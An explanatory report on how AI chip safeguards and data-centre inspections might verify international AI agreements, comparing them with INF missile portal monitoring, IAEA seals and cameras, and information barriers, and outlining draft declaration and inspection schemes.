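# Inspecting data centres and sharing them on neutral ground to verify AI hardware safeguards

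## What a hardware safeguard is and how it can fail

An AI chip is a specialised processor, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU) designed for data centres, that companies and governments use in large numbers to train and run AI models. A data centre houses the chips in racks and supplies power, cooling and fast network links, so that many thousands of chips can work on one computation. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a leading developer using more than 100,000 NVIDIA H100 chips to train a model. That much equipment is hard to hide, and few firms can produce it. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, one company, TSMC of Taiwan, manufactures about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips. Because data and algorithms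 cost almost nothing to copy, proposals for international limits on AI often focus on the chips instead.

A hardware safeguard is a function built into or attached to an AI chip that reports, limits or stops the chip's use. Much of the literature calls it a hardware-enabled mechanism. If two rival states agree to train no model above a certain size, and to have a meter in every chip record how much work the chip does, each state has to know that the other's meters are the agreed ones and still work. This condition, called hardware integrity, means that the chip and its safeguard match the agreed design and that nobody has altered them since.

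The inspecting party is the side that checks, and the inspected party is the side whose facility it checks. Any agreement of this kind raises the questions of whether inspectors who enter a data centre can confirm hardware integrity, and whether a shared facility on neutral ground, which no single party controls, can remove the need to trust one party. No known treaty sends inspectors into AI data centres, so the evidence on both questions comes from proposals, precedents in other fields and commercial practice.

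### What the safeguards do

Hardware safeguards are already common in consumer devices. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), gives the example of the iPhone, which has a security module that lets only legitimate software load. For AI chips, the main functions under discussion are reporting location, recording use, requiring a licence and halting work. Some could be built into network equipment next to the chip, and some would need only an update to firmware, the low-level software that controls a device.

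A trusted server at a known place can check a chip's location by sending it a message and timing its signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets an upper limit on the distance. A reply that arrives after 10 milliseconds can have come from at most 1,500 kilometres away, because light covers about 3,000 kilometres in that time and the signal has to go there and back. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* mentions a successful demonstration with H100 chips. Because a cheat can delay a reply but not speed it up, the method can confirm that a chip is near a server in Malaysia, and so outside China, but a slow reply proves very little. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) relays an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that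 the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best, which is not enough to tell neighbouring data centres apart. A chip's location also does not show who is using it, since customers can rent it from another country.

Safeguards that record a chip's use mostly count arithmetic operations, because the total roughly indicates the size of a training run. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, an engineering survey of 20 mechanisms, Ansari (2026) notes that the H100 already has counters for operations, memory access and power. Its designers meant them for debugging, however, and anyone with access to the firmware interfaces can reach them. Ansari considers them the weakest basis for metering against an opponent who wants to cheat. A related safeguard would record which chips are linked, since training a leading model depends on fast links between chips.

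Under a licence scheme, a chip works only while it holds a valid, digitally signed permission. In the version CNAS describes, the chip's operations use up the licence, and the chip then slows down or switches off. One design by the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, would cut an unlicensed chip to 1 per cent of its performance. An off-switch applies the same idea more drastically. A proposal by the researcher James Petrie, which Ansari summarises, would scatter thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each controlling a piece of essential circuitry. Each block takes about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would occupy 400 million of the H100's 80 billion, or half a per cent. If the licensing authority stops renewing the chip's permission, the blocks cause faults that make the chip useless.

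### Attestation, and the limits of a signature

A report from a chip is worth little unless an outsider can tell which device sent it. The usual tool is attestation, a cryptographically signed statement by a device about its identity and the software it runs. In outline it works like this:

1. At the factory, the manufacturer fuses a secret key into the chip and issues a certificate with which others can recognise signatures made with that key.
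2. When the chip is running, it takes measurements of its firmware and settings. A measurement is a short number computed from the software, and it changes if anyone changes the software.
3. The outsider sends a fresh random number. The chip signs this number together with the measurements, so that nobody can pass off an old report as a new one.
4. The outsider checks the signature against the certificate and compares the measurements with the manufacturer's reference values for approved firmware. If everything matches, the chip passes.

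NVIDIA runs a check of this type in Fleet Intelligence, its monitoring service for data-centre chips. A program on the server collects the signed measurements and sends them to a remote NVIDIA service, which returns a pass or a fail, daily or on demand. Aarne (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, writes that attestation currently lets a third party verify, for example, that a device is a real NVIDIA chip and that it has the latest security updates.

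A valid signature proves that something holding the key signed the report, but not that the key is still in the original chip. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that an adversary with physical access might be able to extract the key. Another device could then answer in the chip's place from where the chip is supposed to be, while the chip itself is used elsewhere. They propose recognising each chip by its physical characteristics instead of a stored key, and in small-scale tests they re-identified chips with up to 100 per cent accuracy. Whether the method would be as accurate across a very large stock of chips, or against deliberate imitation, is an open question.

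Even if the key has stayed in place, the device around it may be compromised. NVIDIA's reference values come from builds of the chip's start-up firmware, so a match is evidence only about the firmware. Someone could rewire a sensor or add a circuit without changing the firmware or its measurements. Related technology also has a poor record against determined attackers. Ansari lists several successful attacks, including Foreshadow and Plundervolt, on SGX, Intel's protected area for sensitive computation inside its ordinary processors.

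Verification also depends on who supplies the reference values. Intel offers its own verifier for NVIDIA chips, but even the version that customers run locally relies on NVIDIA for the reference values and for confirmation that certificates are still valid. This may be acceptable to a company renting computing power, but a state that suspects the manufacturer or its government would still have to trust the manufacturer's information about the chip.

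### What exists and what is still a proposal

The safeguards on the market at the end of 2026 can report on a chip, but versions that would halt it under an international agreement exist only as designs. NVIDIA introduced Fleet Intelligence, a free monitoring program, in 2025. The program only reads data, and Jacobs points out in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that it cannot disable a chip. Its attestation function covers the two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, but not the older generation that includes the H100.

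Use of the service was voluntary at first. On 30 November 2026 NVIDIA announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies whose business is renting out GPUs) outside the United States to use it. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that the service monitors more than 100,000 GPUs by NVIDIA's own count, about as many as one leading developer might use for a single model. NVIDIA will also continue to visit customers' sites to check that delivered chips are still there. The announcement gave no start date, list of chips or penalty for operators who refuse. Just before the announcement, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* noted that NVIDIA does not automatically receive location data from every customer using the software. Compulsion may come from US law instead, since congressional leaders have agreed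 to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. These measures all serve American export controls, under which one side sets the rules, and the same technology would have to do much more to support an agreement between rivals.

| Safeguard | State at the end of 2026 | Ansari's rating, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
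| Location check by timed reply | Software available | Near-term; a tamper-resistant hardware version needs research and development |
| Attestation | On sale in recent chips | Near-term on commercial technology; a version that withstands a hostile state needs research and development |
| Metering of operations | Debugging counters only | Needs research and development |
| Off-switch in the chip | Proposal | Needs research and development |
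| Limit on links between chips, built into the chip | Proposal | Speculative |
| Training that starts only with several parties' consent | Proposal | Speculative |

Experts disagree widely about how far off the stronger versions are. The UN Scientific Advisory Board found estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". For metering, Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years of development, then another four years before enough chips would have it. A proposed secure device called flexHEG would sit beside the chip and enforce rules that several parties can update together. The figures above are only a rough guide for flexHEG, because its physical protection is a separate research problem.

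Protecting the safeguard against tampering is the hardest part. CNAS observes that commercial safeguards do not usually have to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the chip. An inspected state would have both the resources and the access, for years, on its own premises. O'Gara and colleagues therefore treat robust protection against tampering as an unsolved problem. Ansari argues for the more modest standard of tamper evidence, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civil nuclear sites. Under this standard, a seal, enclosure or sensor has to show afterwards that someone has opened or altered a device, but does not have to prevent it. This seems more realistic, but it deters tampering only if someone inspects the devices.

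### Four failures that an outsider must exclude

Under an agreement, each party would report its data centres. Reported data centres are declared sites, and hidden ones are undeclared sites. To rely on hardware safeguards, an inspecting party would have to rule out four different failures, and a visit helps far more with some than with others.

Chips may be missing from a declared site, or the inspected party may have replaced them with other devices. Inspectors could detect a plain shortage by counting chips and comparing serial numbers with delivery records. They would have to look more closely to detect a good substitute, such as a cheaper device in the original casing that signs with an extracted key. Even an accurate count shows only which chips are present during the visit. In a smuggling case that CNAS recounts, the buyer of 2,400 AI chips set up a shell company in Malaysia, installed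 the chips in a local data centre to fool inspectors, and then shipped them to China. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, the blogger Rehman (2026) similarly objects to audits at predictable intervals, because the inspected firm can remove incriminating equipment before the auditors arrive.

The inspected party may also alter the safeguard after installation, for instance by loading different firmware or disconnecting a sensor. Inspectors could in principle find broken seals, opened enclosures or mismatched firmware if someone had applied the seals and recorded the original condition beforehand. On site, they might miss a small change inside the chip package. Aarne proposes covering the time between visits with tamper-evident cameras and access controls that third parties could verify, combined with attestation across the whole data centre. Parts of such a system exist in what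 he calls a patchwork, but they lack the common standards that an agreement would need.

A chip may be flawed or secretly modified during its design or manufacture. An ordinary visit would reveal almost nothing, because all the chips would look the same, the seals would be intact and the signatures would be valid. The chips' owner may also suspect their maker. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reports that China's cybersecurity regulator questioned NVIDIA about whether location features could serve as backdoors, hidden ways for the United States to enter secure systems. PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs* quotes NVIDIA's assurance that its GPUs contain no hardware tracking, kill switches or backdoors. There is a precedent for the concern, since the US National Security Agency's Clipper chip had a built-in backdoor for government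 officials. The UN Scientific Advisory Board concludes that rivals would need multilateral audits of both hardware and software, as well as supply chains secure enough that nobody can manipulate a chip before it is installed. Inspectors could help by taking samples away for chip imaging, in which a laboratory photographs the circuits.

Finally, the chips that matter may be at an undeclared site. Even thorough inspections of declared sites will not find these chips, though they may reveal that some are missing. If a register of manufactured chips showed that a country had received 50,000 and inspectors could find only 40,000, the remaining 10,000 would need an explanation. Otherwise, the search depends on other methods, such as the checks of electricity consumption and infrared images of waste heat that Ansari mentions. A visit could confirm that chips were at a suspected site, but only if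 the inspecting party knew where to go and had the right to enter. Developers can also rent computing power in another country, where the agreement may not apply.

A shared facility would guard against some of these failures but not others. One option the UN Scientific Advisory Board lists is for the parties to jointly build and physically secure neutral data centres for computations too sensitive to run on either side's premises. If both parties monitored the chips from delivery onwards, neither could easily remove or alter them alone. But a neutral site would not remove a backdoor added to the chip at the factory, or rule out a second, undeclared data centre.

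## How arms-control inspectors have checked equipment they did not trust

Since the Cold War, inspectors have gone onto a rival's territory to check missiles and nuclear material that the rival could have hidden or altered. They rarely had free access. Instead, the two sides agreed on a few things that inspectors could count, weigh or measure, then argued about who would supply and handle the instruments. Inspectors of AI chips would face the same questions, and these inspections are the best available evidence of which answers rival states will accept.

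### Watching the gates of a missile factory

In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The most difficult site to check was a plant at Votkinsk, a closed Soviet city about 1,000 kilometres north-east of Moscow. It had assembled the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and was still assembling the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a chapter from the US inspection agency's official history, the two missiles had similar first stages and travelled in similar canisters on similar railcars. Inspectors had only a few differences to go by:

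| | SS-20 (banned) | SS-25 (allowed) |
|---|---|---|
| Number of stages | 2 | 3 |
| Length of second stage | 2.87 metres | 3.07 metres |
| Nuclear warheads | 3 | 1 |

The negotiators settled on portal monitoring, a permanent watch over the entrances of a site, so that controlled items cannot enter or leave unrecorded. Each side could keep up to 30 inspectors outside one plant on the other's territory, day and night, for up to 13 years, but the inspectors could not go inside. In July 1988, 24 American inspectors started work at the Soviet plant at Votkinsk. In the same week, 22 Soviet inspectors began watching a plant in Magna, Utah, that had made rocket motors for the American Pershing II missile.

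The American commander, his deputy and the treaty specialists at Votkinsk were military personnel. A contractor supplied another 23 people, including engineers, electronics technicians, linguists and cooks. The Federation of American Scientists' *Initial Inspections at Votkinsk* describes how they worked in pairs, patrolled the plant's 4.7-kilometre perimeter and watched every vehicle that left. Soviet escorts attended every measurement, and each side kept a copy of the monthly report.

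Under the treaty's inspection protocol, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces, the Soviet side had to declare in advance any shipment big and heavy enough to contain a banned missile. Inspectors at the gate could weigh and measure any departing vehicle, but had to let it go if it was too small or too light. If the Soviet side said a large vehicle carried no missile, it had to demonstrate this. If the vehicle did carry one, inspectors could measure the canister from outside and X-ray its contents with a machine called CargoScan. The machine measured the second stage, so it could detect the 20-centimetre difference between the two missiles. Eight times a year, inspectors could also have a canister opened and look inside.

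Opening eight canisters a year gave strong protection only against large-scale cheating. Suppose 80 missiles left the plant in a year and the inspectors opened eight canisters at random. If one missile were banned, they would have a one-in-ten chance of finding it. If ten were banned, the chance of finding at least one would be about two in three.

The Soviet inspectors in Utah began with simpler tools, a tape measure and a fixed rod. According to the Federation of American Scientists, between 400 and 500 vehicles entered and left the plant each week, and the inspectors used these tools to check whether any large cargo exceeded 3.68 metres in length and 1.02 metres in diameter, the dimensions of the Pershing II's first stage.

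The Americans worked without CargoScan for about 21 months, because Soviet officials had to approve its technical documents, equipment and operating procedures before anyone could use it. In February 1990, with the machine installed and tested, Soviet officials raised further concerns about the storage of its magnetic tapes, joint operation and X-ray safety. According to the Federation of American Scientists, a railcar carrying a missile left the plant on 1 March, and the Soviet side would not let it through the scanner. American inspectors watched it until 9 March, and photographed it and had the canister opened before Soviet officials had it taken away. Two more missiles left that day without a scan. The US Secretary of State protested to the Soviet foreign minister. Experts from both capitals then spent five days at Votkinsk agreeing on changes, and the scanner was running by the end of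 the month.

This dispute shows how much power the inspected party gains when inspectors need its approval to use an instrument. It also shows the value of a second method, since the inspectors could still look inside a canister when they could not scan it. The monitoring continued after the dispute and after the Soviet Union dissolved. It ended on 31 May 2001, according to *The beginning of transparency through Continuous Portal Monitoring under the INF Treaty*, an account by the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency.

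Portal monitoring works less well for AI chips than for missiles, because a person can carry chips out by hand. The inspectors at Votkinsk also needed only to identify the type of missile in a canister, and did not have to check whether someone had altered its circuits. Monitoring the gates of a data centre could help show that nobody had removed or swapped the chips, but it could not detect changes made to them inside the building.

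### Material accounts, seals and cameras

Unlike the inspectors at Votkinsk, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) go inside the facilities they check. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise never to make them and let the agency check their civil nuclear material. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) explains that each state first declares how much nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors then measure the material, compare each facility's layout with the declared plans and keep parts of the facility under surveillance.

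The calculation behind a material account resembles a shop's stocktaking:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms, receives 30 and ships 20, it should end with 110. If inspectors measure 109.5, they have to decide whether measurement error could explain the missing half kilogram. A plant that processes large amounts of powder or liquid will always show some difference. AI chips would be easier to account for, because they are separate objects with serial numbers and the count should match exactly. But the count would not show whether a chip had been altered, a problem that doesn't arise with uranium, which is still uranium whatever anyone does to it.

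Between visits, the agency relies on seals and cameras. Inspectors record each seal's individual features beforehand so that they can later recognise a broken seal or a copy. If a container's seal is intact, they do not need to measure the contents again. However, the seal does not show what was in the container when the inspectors closed it, and it offers no protection if the container has a second way in. Cameras cover places that a seal cannot close, such as a storage pond where operators move fuel around.

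This work is modest in scale for a worldwide system. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) gives the IAEA's figures for 2025: nearly 3,000 field verifications, almost 1,400 cameras, over 24,000 verified seals, nearly 1,000 samples and more than 2,800 satellite images. The IAEA says its work in 2024 covered more than 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations.

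Most visits are routine, but under some agreements inspectors can demand "complementary access" to a location within 24 hours, and sometimes within two hours. They did so 183 times in 2018, out of 3,011 field verifications, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on verification activities in 2018*. Short notice gives an inspected party less time to stage a display like the one in the Malaysian smuggling case.

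Baker writes that the agency's original system concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. After Iraq came close to building a weapon despite inspections, governments strengthened the rules, and inspectors now have more ways to follow up tips from national intelligence services. Baker finds no known major failure in the strongest version of the system, or in the strongest systems for missile treaties and nuclear test bans. This is encouraging, though his count leaves out undiscovered violations.

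Even a well-equipped verification system stops working if inspectors lose access. After military attacks on Iranian nuclear facilities in 2025, the IAEA asked Iran for a special report on its enriched uranium and for updated design information on the damaged sites (IAEA, 2025). It stopped all field verification in Iran in February 2026 because of renewed conflict, and by June it had inspected only the Bushehr power plant (IAEA, 2026). The UK government's *NPT safeguards agreement with Iran* (2026), a joint statement to the IAEA's board, says that the agency could draw no conclusion for 2025 about the material it had been unable to verify, including 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium.

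A similar gap would do more damage in a data centre. Inspectors who return to a uranium store can measure the material again and update the account, but recounting chips would not show whether anyone had altered them in the meantime.

### Who inspects, and how often they use remote monitoring

At Votkinsk each state inspected the other, while the IAEA serves many states. The Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University in Sweden has a database that shows how often treaties have used each arrangement. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari analysed it in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, in connection with a two-day workshop in April 2026. The data cover 99 mechanisms for checking compliance in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. They distinguish between states that inspect each other, organisations that a treaty creates for the purpose, and existing organisations that take on the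 work.

In bilateral treaties, the parties did the inspecting themselves in 95 per cent of cases and institutions did it in 4.9 per cent. In multilateral treaties, institutions did it in 47.4 per cent. Andersson Sundén and colleagues attribute the difference to the difficulty of coordinating hundreds of mutual inspections. They add that other states find it harder to dismiss a neutral body's findings as politically motivated. Institutions also used remote monitoring, such as permanently running cameras and sensors, at eight to nine times the rate of states inspecting each other.

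Ten mechanisms forbid a state to interfere with the other side's surveillance from outside, for example by satellite, and seven forbid it to conceal things from that surveillance. All 17 are in bilateral treaties, so a multilateral AI treaty with such rules would be new. Even without them, states would probably want to watch each other's data centres and power supplies with their own satellites.

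These figures show what negotiators chose, not which choice worked best. They also rest on small numbers. The percentages would fit 61 bilateral and 38 multilateral mechanisms, in which case institutions account for only three of the bilateral cases and 18 of the multilateral ones. The link with remote monitoring may partly reflect the subject of the treaties, since the IAEA has to watch many sites for decades. The pattern still matters for AI chips, because an agreement between two states could follow Votkinsk, but one that included every country with large data centres would probably need its own inspectorate.

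Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose an inspection body that would continuously collect data on electricity use, chip exports and cloud services. It would send inspectors to large sites routinely, at a state's request, or when the data looked abnormal. Some abnormalities would trigger an inspection automatically, because states have often been unwilling to accuse a violator that has a powerful ally.

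They also name three respects in which the comparison with earlier treaties fails. The first is that AI chips are useful for almost everything. The nerve agent sarin has no civilian use, so finding it is enough to establish a violation, whereas the same group of chips can train a medical model or one that carries out cyberattacks. Inspectors would have to judge whether a capability is dangerous, which many earlier inspectors never had to do. This difficulty is smaller if they only check hardware integrity, because whether a chip matches the agreed design does not depend on what its owner uses it for.

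Pay is another problem. Inspectors at the IAEA and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons earn between $80,000 and $130,000 a year. Senior engineers who develop leading AI models may earn between $500,000 and $3 million, so a company could offer an inspector from about four to nearly forty times the salary. The chemical weapons organisation already loses expertise because it limits its staff to seven years' service. The pay gap probably overstates the problem for hardware inspections, because much of the work is counting devices, checking seals and running prescribed tests. The staff at Votkinsk were mostly technicians and support workers rather than missile designers. An inspectorate would still need some experts who could recognise an altered chip, and chip companies would compete for them.

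The last difference is that AI changes faster than chemical weapons do. The procedures that the Chemical Weapons Convention introduced in 1997 are still largely adequate because the weapons have changed little. AI capabilities change in cycles of 6 to 24 months, and inspection procedures would have to keep up. Each new generation of chips would also need its own reference design and tests.

### Why access that reassures also exposes secrets

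Early in 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismic instruments could detect an underground explosion from far away but could not always tell it from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit the site of a suspicious tremor. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year, and the United States asked for seven. Daley, in a 2026 article in War on the Rocks, stresses that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government could accept, rather than the results of a technical calculation.

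Neither seven visits a year nor three could have ruled out cheating. If the instruments had recorded 100 unexplained tremors in a year, seven visits would have left 93 of them unexamined and three would have left 97. Each extra visit would have given the Americans a little more assurance, but also another chance to spy. The two sides also disagreed about other things, including inspection procedures, and they never reached a comprehensive ban. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the only kind that required inspectors on the ground.

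The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, as summarised by Daley, offer a general explanation for such failures. A state will accept limits on its weapons only if it can see enough to judge whether its rival is complying. But what it sees may also reveal weaknesses in the rival that it could exploit in a later crisis or war. In some cases, one side needs more access than the other will tolerate, so no agreement is possible even if both would prefer one. The problem is worst when satellites and other outside methods are not enough and inspectors have to enter places where permitted and forbidden activities go on side by side.

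This explains why some weapons have been easier to limit than others. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe compare missile silos with biological weapons. Silos are large, stay in one place and look like nothing else, so an outsider can count them from above. A fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the building around it may contain valuable commercial processes. Partly because of these difficulties, and partly because of disputes over export controls and defence research, the Biological Weapons Convention still has no standing inspection system.

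The INF Treaty shows that the dilemma is sometimes avoidable. Inspectors at Votkinsk stood outside a plant that made some of the Soviet Union's most modern missiles and used instruments to check only whether each missile that came out was a forbidden type. They learned how many missiles left, which was useful military information, but little about how the plant built them. This worked because a forbidden missile had to pass through the gate and differed measurably from a permitted one. In 1963, by contrast, no distant instrument could distinguish a nuclear test from an earthquake reliably enough, so negotiators had to bargain over inspection visits.

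### Instruments that neither side has to trust

A narrow measurement can replace a broad inspection only if both sides trust the instrument. The inspecting party must know that the results have not been falsified, and the inspected party needs assurance that the instrument collects only the agreed data. INF inspectors dealt with an early form of this problem at missile bases.

The Soviet Union planned to convert some SS-20 bases to the permitted SS-25, and American negotiators feared that an SS-25 canister might conceal an SS-20. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment* explains how inspectors could tell the two apart by their neutrons, since the SS-20's three warheads give off a different pattern from the SS-25's one. In the summer of 1989 an American team took measurements at one base of each type, and its Soviet escorts confirmed the data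 on the spot. These measurements became the benchmark for later inspections, at which the team measured neutrons outside each canister. If the result was within 50 per cent of the benchmark, the missile passed. Otherwise, the Soviet side had to open the canister. After measuring all the canisters, the inspectors could also choose one at random and look inside.

A margin of 50 per cent was enough to distinguish one warhead from three, though it would be too wide for most scientific purposes. The coarse measurement also protected the Soviet side, which let the Americans record the data and graph them. According to *Radiation detection in treaty verification*, a paper from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, no other verification provision in the treaty dealt with the weapons' nuclear components.

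Sandia designed the neutron detector, so the Soviet side had to admit a rival's instrument to its missile bases. Under the inspection protocol, escorts examined all equipment on arrival to make sure it could do nothing unconnected with the inspection. The inspectors then stored it in tamper-proof containers in a room that neither side could open alone. On short-notice inspections, the inspectors could not take photographs themselves. An escort took them at the inspectors' request, using the inspectors' instant camera, and each side received a print.

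But an escort who examines a detector could damage it or adjust it to give false results. The later Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), which covered long-range nuclear weapons, addressed this risk. Under the US State Department's *Annex 15 to the Inspection Protocol*, the escorts' examination must not impair the detector, and the inspecting party may test it again afterwards. START and its successor, New START, used Sandia's detector for a different purpose. Sandia Lab News describes how inspectors under New START checked that objects the inspected party had declared non-nuclear really were. Such a measurement reveals very few secrets, because if the declaration is true, there is no warhead to learn about.

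A treaty that limited warheads themselves would need a much more revealing measurement, because inspectors would have to confirm that an object was a real warhead without opening it. A detailed radiation measurement could provide good evidence, but it would also disclose what the warhead contains and some of how it is built. An information barrier is a device meant to prevent this disclosure. It takes the measurement inside a closed box, compares it with an agreed standard and shows only a yes or a no. Laboratories have built and demonstrated such devices, but the INF and START inspections did not use them.

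The closed box keeps the data secret, so the inspecting party cannot tell whether a "yes" comes from a real warhead or a hidden switch. The inspected party may fear that the box stores or transmits the data. Designing the box jointly reduces both concerns. Engineers from the two sides agree on every component and every line of software, keep the device as simple as possible and leave out anything that could store or send data. Each side can then build and test a copy at home. During an inspection, they can also test the device on an object that should fail, to check that it can show a "no".

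A device may not match its design, even if the design is sound. The parties can check for this by selecting at random from supposedly identical copies. Suppose the inspected party supplies ten devices and has secretly altered one so that it always shows a yes. The inspecting party draws one by lot to measure the warhead and takes the other nine home to dismantle. The altered device has a one in ten chance of being used for the measurement; otherwise, it is dismantled. If the inspected party has altered two or more, at least one will be dismantled. The device that measured the warhead stays behind because it may still contain secret data.

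Random selection works only if the laboratory can find the alteration. It might miss a very small change to a circuit, and ten copies of a flawed design would all have the same flaw. The information barrier also depends on the two sides recording the standard for comparison from a real warhead. If the inspected party provides a fake one, more fakes will later pass. The INF benchmark carried the same risk in principle, but inspectors could have canisters opened, which a warhead inspection would have to avoid.

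Like an information barrier, NVIDIA's attestation service returns a pass or a fail. But NVIDIA alone sets the standard for its service, whereas both sides would agree on an information barrier's design and standard. Some proposals for trusted clusters, which are small groups of computers that both sides have vetted, are meant to give the two sides joint control of the instrument used to check AI computing.

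### Whether AI computing can be inspected in this way

For AI, Daley considers an agreement under which the United States and China would each declare in advance any training run above a certain size and let the other monitor it. A large data centre resembles a missile silo because it is big, fixed and depends on a visible power supply. It also resembles the fermenter, because the same chips may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. To confirm that a run had stayed below the limit, a monitor might ask for the number of chips, the links between them, how heavily they were used and details of the computation. The monitor could also learn from this information how quickly the other state can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites support national security.

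Daley proposes a requirement called filterability. The monitoring system should separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected party should be able to check what the system collected, kept and passed on. The Soviet concern about the storage of CargoScan's tapes suggests that even a relatively simple machine can lead to disputes over the data it retains. In Daley's view, whether filterability can work for AI computing against a hostile state is a matter of conjecture.

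That caution is reasonable because narrow data can reveal more than either side intended. A series of bare confirmations that a laboratory has followed the rules may show how often it runs large experiments. Records of when chips are available may show how reliable a country's computing supply is. An analyst could combine either with satellite images, electricity use and job advertisements, and AI makes such analysis easier. The inspected party also has to consider what its rival might extract from stored data with better tools in ten years. An information barrier reduces what each measurement discloses, but observers can still draw conclusions from the timing and number of measurements.

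Baker is more hopeful. He argues that states have accepted comparable exposure before. Nearly all of them disclosed the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. If researchers develop ways to inspect chips that protect the users' data, he expects the remaining secrecy concerns to be no worse than those that nuclear negotiators overcame. He roughly estimates that inspections would directly cost no more than states accept for nuclear safeguards, provided that the rules cover only very large computations in data centres. Both conclusions depend on inspection methods that did not exist when he wrote, and he notes that states would probably tolerate less cost for verifying AI agreements than for verifying nuclear weapons agreements.

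A different objection, raised in Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem*, is that a missile gives off a physical signal, whereas a model's code shows no outward sign of how the model will behave in a conflict. This is a strong objection to treaties on model behaviour but a weaker one to treaties on computing, which uses measurable amounts of power and hardware. Hardware integrity falls between the two. Inspectors can count, seal and dismantle chips, but an altered safeguard may differ from a genuine one only in its firmware or in a few microscopic circuits, with no equivalent of the 20-centimetre difference between the two Soviet missiles.

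Baker recommends starting with a limited inspection system whose powers and methods states can extend later. The strongest nuclear inspection systems all grew out of weaker ones. The IAEA's early inspections covered only research reactors, and the United States and the Soviet Union allowed inspections of their intermediate-range missiles before allowing inspections of the long-range missiles that mattered more to both.

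## A data-centre inspection, step by step

The procedure for inspecting an AI data centre exists only on paper, mostly in three published schemes. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) is an early one and lists ten ways to detect forbidden AI training or data centres, including visits by inspectors. The other two come from staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US organisation that wants governments to halt work on AI far more capable than people. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates how feasible several dozen checks would be against a state willing to spend billions of dollars on cheating. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty that would ban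 the largest training runs and set up a technical body to coordinate inspections, under a council that at first consists of the United States and China. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty does not exist today.

### Declaring the site

An inspection begins with paperwork, months before inspectors travel. Under the draft agreement, each party has 120 days from entry into force to find its AI chips, bring them into declared sites and submit a register. The register lists the location, type and number of the chips, how they are linked, and each chip's serial number or other unique identifier, if it has one. Each party must update its register at least every 90 days.

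The duty to declare applies to any linked or neighbouring group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. This threshold follows from the draft's limits on training. At a realistic but optimistic speed, 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² operations, the point at which a training run needs approval, and two years to perform 10²⁴, the point at which the draft bans the run.

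Scher and Thiergart also consider a register of buildings, which could include data centres with no AI chips because an owner might install some later. A register of every data centre that uses more than one megawatt, enough for roughly 1,000 H100s, would list thousands or tens of thousands of sites. Most would contain nothing of interest, which is one reason Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than buildings.

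Inspectors can verify a declaration only by comparing it with other evidence. The best evidence for new chips is the manufacturers' output, since fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones. Chips sold before the agreement are harder to trace because nobody has kept a central record of them. A state that wanted a secret reserve would probably leave some of these older chips out of its declaration.

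The draft agreement also includes rules to make the declared sites easy to inspect. Owners should avoid mixing AI chips with other computers. Every site should be within 12 hours' travel of an airport with scheduled international flights, and a state may not spread its chips over so many places that nobody can monitor them all. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of smaller groups of chips might have to move them into a bigger facility and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

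Scher and colleagues mention a more gradual timetable, in which states would declare sites with more than 100,000 H100s or the equivalent within ten days, and those with more than 10,000 within the following thirty. This would give the inspectorate time to grow, but also give a dishonest state more time to hide its smaller sites.

### Notice and access

Wasil and colleagues describe three kinds of inspection. Periodic inspections follow a schedule, while continuous monitoring keeps inspectors on site at all times. Challenge inspections, an idea from the Chemical Weapons Convention, take place at short notice when someone suspects a violation.

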